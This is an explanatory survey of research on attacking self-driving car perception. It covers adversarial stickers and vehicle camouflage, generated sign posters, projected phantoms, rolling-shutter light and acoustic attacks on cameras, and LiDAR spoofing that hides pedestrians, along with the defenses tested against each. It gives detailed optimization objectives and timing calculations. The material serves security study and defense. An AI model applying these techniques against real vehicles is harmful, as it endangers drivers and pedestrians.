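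Sitawarin and colleagues mainly tested adversarial training as a defense, in which developers add adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data. They then attacked the defended model digitally, with full access to it. The attack success rate fell from 54.3% to 2.5% for altered traffic signs and from 85.7% to 11.4% for logos. They emphasize that logos still succeeded more often, probably because all the adversarial training examples were altered traffic signs. Chen and colleagues did not test adversarial training, and considered it unclear whether it would work against changes as large and visible as theirs.

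Another proposed defense is to redesign the signs themselves. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tests this defense digitally against several attacks, including a multi-sticker version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. The paper treats its accuracy figures as a lower bound because errors in making and photographing real stickers would probably weaken the attack.

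### Whole-vehicle camouflage

A road sign is flat and faces traffic, but other road users see a car from every side. To hide the car, an attacker needs a pattern that wraps around its body and still works when only part of the pattern is visible. Such a pattern is hard to optimize because simulators that render realistic cars often don't provide a gradient.

Zhang and colleagues devised the first physical vehicle camouflage, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). They trained a second neural network to predict how the detector would score a simulated car with a given pattern, then used that network's gradient to search for a pattern with a low detection score. They alternated between improving the network and improving the pattern. A later method, the Differentiable Transformation Attack, uses a network that learns how a pattern's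 appearance changes when the simulator draws it on a car.

Duan and colleagues' *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (2021) belongs to this line of work, and *TACO* (2024), which applies camouflage to trucks, cites it. Later work has focused on making the simulation more realistic. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) optimizes the camouflage over many camera positions and weather combinations, and matches the simulated paint to the material of the physical camouflage.

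Early camouflage patterns often looked like random mosaics, which would draw attention on a real street. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) starts from an image-editing model instead. Its objective combines fooling the detector with keeping the vehicle's structure intact and its style consistent. The attacker still has to cover a whole vehicle with the pattern, which takes far more work than putting a sticker on a sign.

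### Generated pictures that read as signs

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to make pictures that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but most people do not. Such a picture could pass for graffiti or an advertisement, and the attacker does not have to touch a real sign.

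The method, DiffSign, doesn't adjust the picture pixel by pixel. It adjusts the random noise from which the generator builds the picture, so the result still looks like something the generator would draw. The objective combines two losses:

$$L=L_s+\lambda L_d$$

The detection loss $L_d$ is high while the detector's score for the target sign is below its threshold. The similarity loss $L_s$ uses an image-text matching model to compare the picture with a text description of its harmless content, such as a ghost. Without $L_s$, the word "STOP" often appears in the picture, so people can recognize the sign.

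Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as 60-centimeter posters and filmed them outdoors at distances of up to 30 meters. The detector, YOLO v5, reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames. The rate for a 5 km/h speed limit sign was above 96% in sun, under cloud and at night, but the rate for a stop sign fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night. The posters also fooled six detectors that the researchers had not used in the optimization, which reported the stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames in daylight tests from straight ahead. This was a marked improvement on *ShapeShifter*, which transferred poorly to other detectors. The researchers also report fooling the sign recognition systems of two production cars.

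Resemblance to a stop sign partly explains why the detector mistakes a red octagon with a ghost on it for one. When the researchers left the text out of their prompts, only 19% of participants recognized a stop sign, but the detector still found one in 82% of images. Leaving out the shape or color reduced the detector's rate more, which suggests that it relies less on the lettering than people do. But resemblance alone isn't enough. Without the detection loss, the success rate in digital tests dropped to 0.9% of images.

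The posters were meant to be inconspicuous, but only 21% of the 121 people surveyed thought they were looking at a real sign, and only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues tested their pictures against several existing defenses. Of three tools for finding adversarial patches, NutNet was the most effective. It cut the attack success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through. These tools look for areas that differ from natural images, and a generated picture differs very little. ContraNet, another kind of defense, checks whether an image's content agrees with the label the system gives it. It caught pictures without text but missed some with lettering, even when people could not read the lettering.

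For these tests, the researchers did not optimize new pictures to defeat each defense, so an attacker who knew the defense might do better. They suggest training detectors to rely more on a sign's text. An attacker would then have to include readable text, which would make the fake easier for people to recognize. Another possible defense is to check the context, for example whether the other sensors' data fit the supposed sign. Sitawarin and colleagues suggested this in 2018 but left it for future work.

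*The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts the pattern around a sign's edge to make it less noticeable, since drivers tend to look at the symbol or text in the middle. The paper tests the attack on four sign recognition networks in a white-box setting and reports that it transfers well between models.

### Drawings for a single viewpoint

Expectation over transformation is meant to make a pattern work from any position, whereas *PHANTOM* (2025) targets one viewing position. It uses anamorphic drawing, the technique behind pavement art that looks three-dimensional from one spot and stretched from anywhere else. A marking painted flat on the road can then look like a solid object to a car's camera at the right position, which the paper calls the "sweet spot".

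Geometry limits the height of the object that such a drawing can depict. Suppose the camera is at height $H$ and the imaginary object, of height $h$, stands at distance $D$. The camera would see the top of the object in the same direction as a point on the road at distance $DH/(H-h)$, so the drawing must extend from $D$ to that point. For a camera 1.5 meters above the road, an object half a meter tall and 10 meters away requires a drawing 5 meters long. A one-meter object at the same distance requires 20 meters, and a drawing on a flat road cannot depict an object as tall as the camera.

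A moving car also passes quickly through the positions from which the pattern works. This would defeat a hiding attack, which has to suppress detections throughout the car's approach. An appearing attack may need much less time. In the stop-sign system that Shen and colleagues built, four detections at 20 frames a second were enough to open a track, and a car at 50 km/h covers less than 3 meters in that time. If obstacle tracking worked the same way, a brief illusion could be enough to make the car start braking. A LiDAR would still measure a flat road where the illusion appears, so the danger is greatest for cars that rely on cameras alone.

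### Stripes and stereo depth

Some cars estimate distance with two side-by-side cameras. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, a disparity of $d$ pixels corresponds to a distance of $fB/d$.

The software finds $d$ by looking for the best match between the two images. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes how a repeating pattern disrupts this. If $C(x,d)$ is the mismatch at point $x$ for a given disparity, and the pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

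$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)\quad\text{for any whole number }n$$

so several wrong disparities match almost as well as the right one. For example, with $f=1{,}000$ pixels and $B=0.3$ meters, an object 10 meters away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the software matches each stripe with its neighbor, the disparity becomes 20 or 40 pixels, and the object seems to be 15 or 7.5 meters away.

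A team led by Sara Rampazzi found that simple visual patterns can trick multiple sensors, algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle's perception system perceived part of the vehicle ahead as closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The attacker does not need to know which model the car uses, and the error can also occur without an attacker, for instance near a striped fence.

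The minimum size of an effective pattern is less clear. The Florida researchers say that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. In *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated pattern on a small patch had almost no effect, with an estimated distance of 7.1 meters against a true distance of 7. The paper concludes that small patches need a more structured design. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers tested such designs by driving a small ground vehicle with stereo cameras toward two patches, stopping 2 meters away. They had no LiDAR to measure the true distances, so they used estimated distances as the reference.

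Attackers can also combine this approach with vehicle camouflage. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes covering an object with a texture that makes the object's estimated depth blend into the background. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real stereo images and report that it led a full perception system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

Rampazzi's team developed defenses that deal with the ambiguous match itself. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognizes repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing a wrong depth. For AI models, the team changed how the models respond to such patterns. It tested both defenses in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed site. The university's announcement gives no success rates and mentions no test against an attacker who knows about the defenses. The team is due to present the full study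 at a computer security conference in November 2026.

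## Light, sound and electromagnetic interference aimed at cameras

A printed pattern affects every passing car until someone removes it, but an attacker can switch a light on for one car and then off again, leaving nothing on the sign or the road for an investigator to find. Sound and electromagnetic interference are just as short-lived, and they can disturb parts of the camera that a sticker cannot affect.

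A camera produces an image in several steps. Light from the scene passes through a lens, and a sensor measures it, often one row of pixels at a time. Electronics and software then adjust properties such as brightness and color. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues surveyed 42 security papers in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* and found that much of the research overlooks this complexity. Attacks with light and sound differ mainly in which step they exploit.

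### Projected and displayed phantoms

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, defines a phantom as a flat image, projected or shown on a digital screen, that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. Like a printed poster of a person, a phantom needs no computed adversarial pattern. A picture of a pedestrian has a pedestrian's outline and colors, so a detector trained only on real objects often mistakes it for a real one. The earlier *MobilBye* (2019) called adversarial patterns on signs impractical in real life and instead described a way to spoof the camera of a commercial Mobileye driver-assistance unit from a drone.

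Nassi and colleagues tested two commercial systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. They projected a human figure in front of a Tesla traveling at 29 km/h on a closed road. The car detected a pedestrian and braked to 23 km/h. In another test, they put a television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played an advertisement with a stop sign added to one corner for half a second, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car. The Mobileye unit gave false notifications in response to phantom road signs.

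The researchers also measured how long a phantom must last to be detected. They projected stop signs onto a white screen 2 meters in front of the Tesla, and the car detected every sign that lasted longer than 0.416 seconds. The Nassi team's project page gives a minimum of 0.125 seconds for the Tesla billboard test, but *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarizing an article in Wired, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 for the Mobileye. The report's figures fit the screen test better. Either way, the abstract exaggerates in describing an object that appears "for a few milliseconds". A driver looking in the right direction could notice a sign that lasts half a second, though probably not in time to work out why the car was stopping.

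These demonstrations took place on closed roads, and only the timing test measured a success rate. A television in the middle of the road is closer to the car's path than a real billboard would be. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, reported that a phantom could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which should have detected a solid object where the figure appeared. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla took a "better safe than sorry" approach and let the car brake for an object that only the camera detected. If so, having several sensors is not enough to keep a car from reacting to a phantom. The outcome depends on how the system handles conflicting readings, and a rule that ignores objects detected only by the camera could make the car miss a real pedestrian.

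*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a test with fake lane lines projected onto a track. It describes phantoms as exploiting a model's intended function rather than its vulnerabilities. A defense therefore has to check whether a detected object is real.

Nassi and colleagues' defense, GhostBusters, does this with four small neural networks, using only the camera image. One checks whether the place makes sense for a road sign, another whether the surface looks like a sign or like bricks or leaves, and another whether the sign is unusually bright. The fourth estimates depth from the way the scene shifts as the car moves. A fifth network combines their findings. *Phantom of the ADAS* reports that the system caught 99.4% of phantoms in tests without rejecting any real sign. Across seven sign detectors, it reduced the attack success rate of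 phantom signs from about 90% to below 1% on average.

The training and test images came from the same night drives, and the fake signs were projections on nine surfaces. The results therefore don't show how well GhostBusters would work by day, on digital billboards or against phantom pedestrians. In tests against eight white-box attacks, the combined system was much more accurate than any of its networks alone, because a change that fooled one network often left evidence that another could detect.

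### Patterns projected onto signs

A projector can also hide a real sign, but this requires a computed pattern. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020), short for "short-lived adversarial perturbations", adapted expectation over transformation to projected light. The main difference from printing is that a projector can only add light, so most projected colors leave a red stop sign some shade of red, while a sticker can make part of it black or white.

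The researchers therefore photographed a sign under various projected colors and trained a small network $\mathcal{P}(x,w)$ to predict how a sign $x$ will look in the camera image when a projector shines the picture $w$ on it. They then solved

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{t_i\sim T,\,m_j\sim M}\,J\big(f(t_i+m_j\cdot\mathcal{P}(x,w))\big)+\lambda\|\mathcal{P}(x,w)-x\|_p+\mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here $t_i$ is a road background and $m_j$ places the sign in it at some size and angle. For a detector $f$, the loss $J$ sums the stop-sign probabilities over all candidate boxes, so minimizing $J$ hides the sign from the detector. The last two terms limit the visible change and favor smooth patterns, as in the sticker attacks.

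Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack indoors on two detectors and on the two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built in 2017. They filmed the stop sign from 1 to 12 meters away, at angles of up to 30 degrees, under different levels of room light measured in lux. The table shows the share of video frames in which each model failed to recognize the sign under a projection optimized for that model.

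| Ambient light | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN | American-sign classifier | German-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 100.0% | 48.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 57.5% | 7.2% |

Ambient light is about 400 lux at sunrise or sunset on a clear day, and about 18,000 lux on a sunny day. The attack is therefore limited to dusk, dawn, night and very dark weather. Mask R-CNN, a successor to Faster R-CNN, resisted the attack best, sometimes recognizing the sign from its octagonal outline alone, but it took about 14 times as long as YOLO v3 to process an image.

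For an outdoor test, the researchers set up a sign on a private road shortly before sunset, in about 120 lux, and drove toward it at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on, using the same patterns as indoors. Between 18 and 7 meters from the sign, the attack succeeded in every frame against the classifiers and in more than 77% of frames against the detectors. A car at this speed needs less than 3 meters to brake, so the test covered the approach well, but it started too close to the sign to cover braking from 50 km/h.

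A 77% success rate may also be too low to make a car ignore the sign. If the remaining detections were spread along the approach, a tracker like the one Shen and colleagues built would keep tracking the sign. But in an appearing attack, tracking helps the attacker. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

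In these tests, the projector stood 2 meters from the sign, where passers-by would easily notice it. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that more powerful projectors could produce enough light from 7.5 to 13 meters away in the dimmest conditions. High-beam headlights would weaken the attack.

Patterns transferred to other models mainly in low light. At 120 lux, the YOLO v3 pattern hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of frames, but in only 3.6% at 300 lux. Google's commercial image-recognition service missed the sign in all frames at 120 lux and in 72.3% at 300 lux. The researchers tested the service only on frames taken within 6 meters of the sign, because it missed most unaltered signs from farther away.

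One of the defenses the researchers tested, SentiNet, looks for a small area of the image that controls the model's output. A projection covers the whole sign, and it evaded SentiNet in 93% to 100% of frames. Adversarial training of the classifiers worked better and lowered normal accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At 120 lux, it reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% of frames to 20.2% for the German-sign classifier and 0.06% for the American one. But at 300 lux, the German-sign classifier's rate fell only from 56.5% to 48.2%. The researchers did not try adversarial training on detectors or optimize new projections against the defended classifiers.

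Reflected light may be enough to carry out an attack without a projector. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected off a round mirror made a model misclassify a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. They also describe patches that are inconspicuous by day but reflect a car's headlights back toward it at night, causing the sign recognition system to misclassify the sign.

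### Light aimed into the lens

When a bright lamp shines at a camera, some of its light bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor. This creates faint extra images called ghosts, a form of lens flare. *GhostImage* (2020) used a projector instead of a lamp, so that the ghost carried a picture. A false object then appears in the camera's image at a spot where the attacker has placed nothing.

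Automatic exposure makes the ghost easier to see. The camera shortens its exposure when the scene gets brighter, which darkens the rest of the image. If a bright light makes the camera cut its exposure to a quarter, a sign that the light does not illuminate will be a quarter as bright in the raw image. The ghost dims too, but the attacker can brighten its source. Aiming is harder than in a projection attack because the ghost's position depends on the angle between the light and the lens, which changes as the car moves.

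An attacker can blind a camera with enough light. The sensor's pixels reach their maximum value and no longer record differences in the scene. Kühr and colleagues used their own test equipment to show that high dynamic range imaging can reduce this effect. One form combines images taken with different settings, so a short exposure can preserve detail that a longer one loses.

Infrared light can have similar effects without alerting anyone nearby, because silicon sensors respond to some wavelengths just beyond red that people cannot see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks this light, but a camera without one records it as visible color. Sato and colleagues (2024) used this effect to attack road signs. They aimed an infrared laser at the sign rather than the lens, and the reflection formed a pattern that the camera recorded but a person beside the sign would not see. An infrared filter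 would remove most of the pattern, but it would also remove light that helps some cameras at night.

### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Many camera sensors use a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row, so each row records the scene at a slightly different moment. If the delay between rows is $r$ and a light flickers with period $P$, the image contains stripes that repeat every $P/r$ rows. Suppose a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows. A light that flickers 500 times a second will produce a bright and a dark band in every 100 rows. A person sees only steady light because the flicker is too fast for the eye. An attacker can make the stripes colored by varying the light's color as well as its brightness.

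The stripes also depend on the exposure time $\tau$, during which each row collects light. For a light whose brightness varies smoothly, averaging over this time multiplies the contrast of the stripes by

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi\tau/P)}{\pi\tau/P}\right|$$

With the same light, a half-millisecond exposure preserves about 90% of the stripes' contrast, while a 2-millisecond exposure covers one full flicker cycle and removes the stripes completely. Cameras use short exposures in bright surroundings, where daylight partly masks an attacker's lamp. In the dark, the lamp stands out more, but the longer exposure weakens the stripes.

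*Rolling Colors* (2022) applied this principle to traffic lights. The researchers aimed a laser into the camera to put a colored stripe over the traffic light in the image, so that a recognition system could mistake red for green or green for red. Because the laser shines into the lens, the stripe can extend well beyond the traffic light.

GhostStripe, an attack from 2024, illuminates a road sign with flickering light-emitting diodes so that stripes appear only on the sign in the camera's image. Gupta and Passerone report its developers' claim that the stripes are invisible to people and consistently cause sign recognition to fail. Consistent failure is hard to achieve because the stripes move up or down between frames unless the flicker is synchronized with the camera. The attacker must also adjust the pattern as the car approaches, because the sign fills more rows of the image and a pattern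 that fits it at 30 meters covers only part of it at 10.

A camera that exposes all its rows at once would prevent the stripes, though a flickering light could still change the brightness of the whole image. Reading the rows in a random order would scatter each stripe across the picture. Both measures change the sensor, so a carmaker could not easily add them to cars already on the road.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

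Some cameras have an image stabilizer, in which a motion sensor measures how the camera is shaking and a mechanism shifts the lens or the image sensor to compensate. *Poltergeist* (2021) used sound to disturb a tiny vibrating structure inside the motion sensor, so that it registered movement when the camera was still. The stabilizer then compensated for this false movement and blurred the picture.

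If the false reading is a rotation at rate $\omega$ and the lens has a focal length of $f$ pixels, the blur during an exposure $\tau$ is about $f\omega\tau$ pixels long. With $f=1{,}000$, a false rotation of half a radian (29 degrees) per second and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, everything in the image smears by 10 pixels. A 75-centimeter sign 25 meters away is 30 pixels wide, so a third of its width would blur into its surroundings. The blur can hide an object from a detector, change its label or create a shape that the detector reports as something else. The attacker controls the direction and amount of blur but not the individual pixels, so producing a chosen object is harder than hiding one.

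The attack has no effect on a camera without a stabilizer of this kind. If the camera has one, the car could compare the stabilizer's readings with those from its other motion sensors, since a real jolt should register on several of them. Sound can also disturb the movable lens of a variable-focus camera, according to Kühr and colleagues.

Electromagnetic interference acts after the sensor has turned light into electrical charge. The camera's circuits read this charge as a small voltage, and a strong radio signal can add to that voltage before the camera converts it into a pixel value. Kühr and colleagues cite an attack on CCD sensors as their example. Most car cameras use the other common type, CMOS, which converts charge to voltage inside each pixel, so the result may not apply to them.

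### Emergency-vehicle lights

Flashing lights can also disrupt detection without an attack. Teslas using Autopilot crashed into parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. Investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but the technical causes remained unclear. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the emergency lights could have made the parked vehicles harder to detect.

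Researchers fitted flashing lights to ordinary cars and filmed them with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's. They then ran four public object detectors on the footage. In the Tesla recording, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, the scores swung widely and at times fell below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, a detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. In recordings from another camera, all four detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the rate at which the lights flashed.

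Feldman and colleagues attribute the swings to lens flare, which changes the car's colors in the image. With a set of red and blue lights, Faster R-CNN gave the car a confidence below 0.4 in about 20% of frames, whereas a blue set had little effect. None of the three object trackers tested made up for the missed detections.

Darkness made the problem worse. The researchers filmed a car from five meters away as daylight faded. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in complete darkness. That is still above the detection thresholds in Shen and colleagues' stop-sign tests, so a system with those settings would still have detected the car.

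None of the tests used Tesla's own detector or a car driving itself toward the lights. *PaniCar* therefore identifies a plausible contributing cause of the crashes but does not show that it caused any of them. NHTSA told the researchers it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency flashing lights under certain circumstances. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment fell outside its program for reporting security flaws.

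The researchers' countermeasure, Caracetamol, uses one network to remove flare from the image and then runs a detector retrained on night scenes with added emergency lights. It also runs the original detector on the unaltered image so that it doesn't miss anything that detector would have found. In online videos of real emergency vehicles, flare removal and retraining together raised YOLO v3's average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71 and the share of detections above 0.5 from 51% to 100%. The share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so the main benefit was steadier detection. Average confidence rose from 0.63 to 0.81 for the Faster R-CNN detector, but only from 0.49 to 0.56 for SSD. Removing the flare added about 5 milliseconds per image.

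Feldman and colleagues did not test Caracetamol against a deliberate attack. They argue that an attacker cannot build an adversarial pattern into emergency lighting. The rolling-shutter attacks cast doubt on that claim, because they put a pattern into the camera's image using only the timing and color of a flashing light.

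## False and missing returns in LiDAR and radar

Unlike cameras, LiDAR and radar send out their own signals and measure the echoes, so an attacker can send a signal that the sensor registers as an echo. This false signal can make the system detect an obstacle that does not exist, or displace the echoes from a real pedestrian so that the system no longer detects anyone there.

### How a false pulse becomes a point

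A LiDAR calculates distance from an echo's round-trip time $t$ as $d=ct/2$. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds gives a distance of 30 meters, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 meters.

After each shot, the LiDAR waits briefly for an echo. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that an ordinary sensor cannot distinguish other light arriving in this period from a real echo. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the shot, the LiDAR records a point 15 meters away in the direction it is scanning. The attacker can move the point nearer or farther by changing the delay, but only along that line.

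A real echo often arrives in the same period as the false pulse. The false pulse replaces it if the LiDAR keeps only the strongest echo and the false pulse is stronger, or if the LiDAR keeps only the first echo and the false pulse is earlier. Either way, the attack adds a false point and removes a real one. To hide an object, the attacker has to remove most of its points.

The simplest attack, which Petit and colleagues demonstrated in 2015, relays the LiDAR's own pulse back to it. Because the pulse has to reach the attacker first, the false point cannot be closer than the attacker. Placing a point closer, as Shin and colleagues did in 2017, works only if the LiDAR fires on a schedule the attacker can predict. If the attacker is 20 meters away and wants a point at 5 meters, the false pulse must arrive 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. The pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to reach the LiDAR,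 so the attacker must send it about 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR fires.

### False obstacles

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether false LiDAR points could make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, report an obstacle about 5 meters in front of the car. In the lab, they could place about 100 false points in the output of a VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR made by Velodyne. About 60 of the points were reliable, and all of them fell within a sector 8 degrees wide.

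The researchers added these points to LiDAR data from real streets and ran Apollo's perception software on the result. The software reported no false obstacle, even when they moved the points to 100 other directions or tried 100 random shapes. A real car at that distance returns many more points over a wider angle.

They then treated the false points as an adversarial example. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid and describes each cell by features such as the number of points in it and the height of the highest one. From these features, a neural network estimates which cells belong to an obstacle. In simplified form, the attack solves

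$$\min_{T'\in\mathcal{A}}\;L_{\text{adv}}\big(x\oplus\Phi(T');\,M\big)$$

Here $x$ is the grid for the real scene, $T'$ is the set of false points, $\Phi$ converts those points into grid features, $\oplus$ merges the two grids, and $M$ is the model. The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when Apollo is likely to report an obstacle in the chosen place. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the patterns that the laser can produce, based on the lab measurements. An attacker can rotate a recorded pattern or change its distance and height, but cannot place every point freely.

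Standard optimization succeeded in 30% of attempts on average because it often got stuck on a pattern that no small change would improve. Combining it with a broader search raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another from leaving a traffic light. The attack was white-box, and the researchers did not fire a laser at a car on the road.

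In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) developed a black-box version of the attack, which does not require knowing the model's parameters. A car that is mostly hidden behind another returns only a few points, but a detector still has to recognize it. The attacker can place a similarly sparse pattern on the open road in front of the victim. About 200 points were enough to make the detector report a car there.

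### Removing real objects

Attackers can also use predicted timing to hide objects. Most LiDARs discard points below a minimum distance because very short pulse travel times are hard to measure accurately. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues moved an object's points into this zone so the system would delete them. They could remove about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian. They tested the attack on a moving target only at speeds up to 5 km/h.

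*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, describes another system from 2023, PLA-LiDAR, that could inject thousands of points. Its developers tested it by having one vehicle attack another while the two drove side by side.

### What newer sensors changed

Earlier studies had each tested a single LiDAR model, usually the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured attacks on nine models, six of them from a newer generation.

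They first improved the attack on the VLP-16, injecting more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees. Imitating a nearby car takes only about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker could fake a complete car on this sensor without exploiting any weakness in the detector. Individual injected points were off by about 10 centimeters, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimeters between frames.

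An attacker could inject a pattern of their choice into only one of the seven LiDARs in the injection test, the VLP-16, which undermined a central assumption of the earlier work. Another older model fired two lasers at once, so each false pulse produced two points at the same distance. The newer models had features that manufacturers had added to prevent interference between nearby LiDARs.

One of these features, timing randomization, varies the interval between shots. If an attacker mispredicts a shot's timing by $\Delta t$, the false point's distance is off by $c\,\Delta t/2$. The standard deviation of this error ranged from 1.5 to 110 meters across five sensors, enough to scatter a car-shaped pattern along the LiDAR's lines of sight.

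The researchers simulated these errors and tested whether a detector called PointPillars still reported the false car. They used five versions of the detector, each trained on different driving data. The table shows the share of simulated attacks that succeeded.

| Training data | Without randomization | With randomization, average over five sensors |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
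| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions of the detector trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could detect a car from as few as 10 points, so scattering the false points made little difference. But this sensitivity made them better at detecting a real car after an attack had removed most of its points. Tuning a detector to resist one kind of attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

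The second feature, pulse fingerprinting, marks the LiDAR's own pulses. One sensor sent two pulses for each measurement and apparently accepted an echo only if the gap between its two pulses matched. Random false pulses sometimes matched, producing up to 113 false points. To simulate this, the researchers kept 100 random points from a car-shaped pattern, and the injection success rate fell by only 3% on average.

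Removal attacks proved harder to stop. The researchers developed one, called high-frequency removal, that works without predicting the LiDAR's timing. The attacker sends pulses more often than the LiDAR fires, so every measurement in the targeted area receives a false return. If the attacker sends $f$ pulses a second, one arrives within $1/f$ seconds of each shot, and the point lands at a random distance between 0 and $c/2f$, where $c$ is the speed of light. This scatters the object's points, so its shape disappears. In an outdoor test with five real cars, Apollo's detector missed all of them for more than 10 seconds.

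The researchers also simulated a car running Apollo as it drove toward a stationary sedan at 40 km/h, with ten runs for each sensor and starting distance. With the older sensors and one with randomized timing, the car hit the sedan in every run if the attack began at least 18 meters away. Eighteen meters is roughly the braking distance at this speed, given the deceleration in Shen and colleagues' stop-sign system. With the fingerprinted sensor, the car never hit the sedan at any distance tested. In separate tests, the attack did sometimes hide the sedan from the detector, but probably not consistently enough to defeat tracking.

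### Attacks at road speed

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested the attack on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof at up to 60 km/h. The attack equipment stood beside the road and tracked the LiDAR from 110 meters away. The researchers tried to hide a pedestrian standing 2 meters from the lane, and measured the results once the car was within 70 meters.

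The researchers first used high-frequency removal against a LiDAR with randomized timing. With the car traveling at 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time between 70 and 20 meters. They give 20 meters as the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian at that point would have almost no chance of stopping in time.

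Fingerprinted sensors required a different version of the attack. Sending pulses more often increases the chance of matching the fingerprint, but it also overheats the attacker's laser and weakens its pulses. The researchers therefore fired only while the LiDAR was scanning toward the target object, which gave the laser time to cool. This version was gray-box because the attacker had to know part of the scan's timing. In stationary tests, the attack removed 96% of the points in the target area for one fingerprinted LiDAR and all of them for another.

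The road results for the second sensor are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h, the attack success rate was 100% beyond 40 meters but fell to 50% between 30 and 20 meters. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time between 40 and 10 meters. The evidence is clearest at 50 to 70 meters, where the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack and never during one.

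In a separate test, the open-source driving software Autoware controlled a small vehicle with an older LiDAR. The software normally stopped the vehicle 7 meters from an inflatable car, but during the removal attack the vehicle drove into it. When the vehicle was traveling at 15 km/h, a false wall made it stop and wait until the attack ended.

These tests show that false or missing points can change how a vehicle drives. But the researchers ran the collision test at only 5 km/h to avoid damage, and did not test the whole attack, from laser to collision, at 60 km/h. Autoware detected objects by grouping nearby points rather than with a neural network. The road was flat and straight, and the attackers knew the LiDAR's height in advance. In their earlier study, the researchers could not test the LiDARs in Waymo's robotaxis because Waymo does not sell them.

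Zhang and colleagues consider it hard to create a false obstacle within 5 meters of a car that has modern sensors and robust detectors. They suggest that an attacker could instead create a false moving object farther away. If the car's software predicts that the object will cross the car's path, the car may brake hard before the object comes close. The attack would have to last many frames for the software to track the object's motion.

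### Electromagnetic interference

Electromagnetic interference affects the LiDAR's electronics directly. The attack in *EMI-LiDAR* (2023) disturbed the timing circuits, where a one-nanosecond shift moves a point by 15 centimeters.

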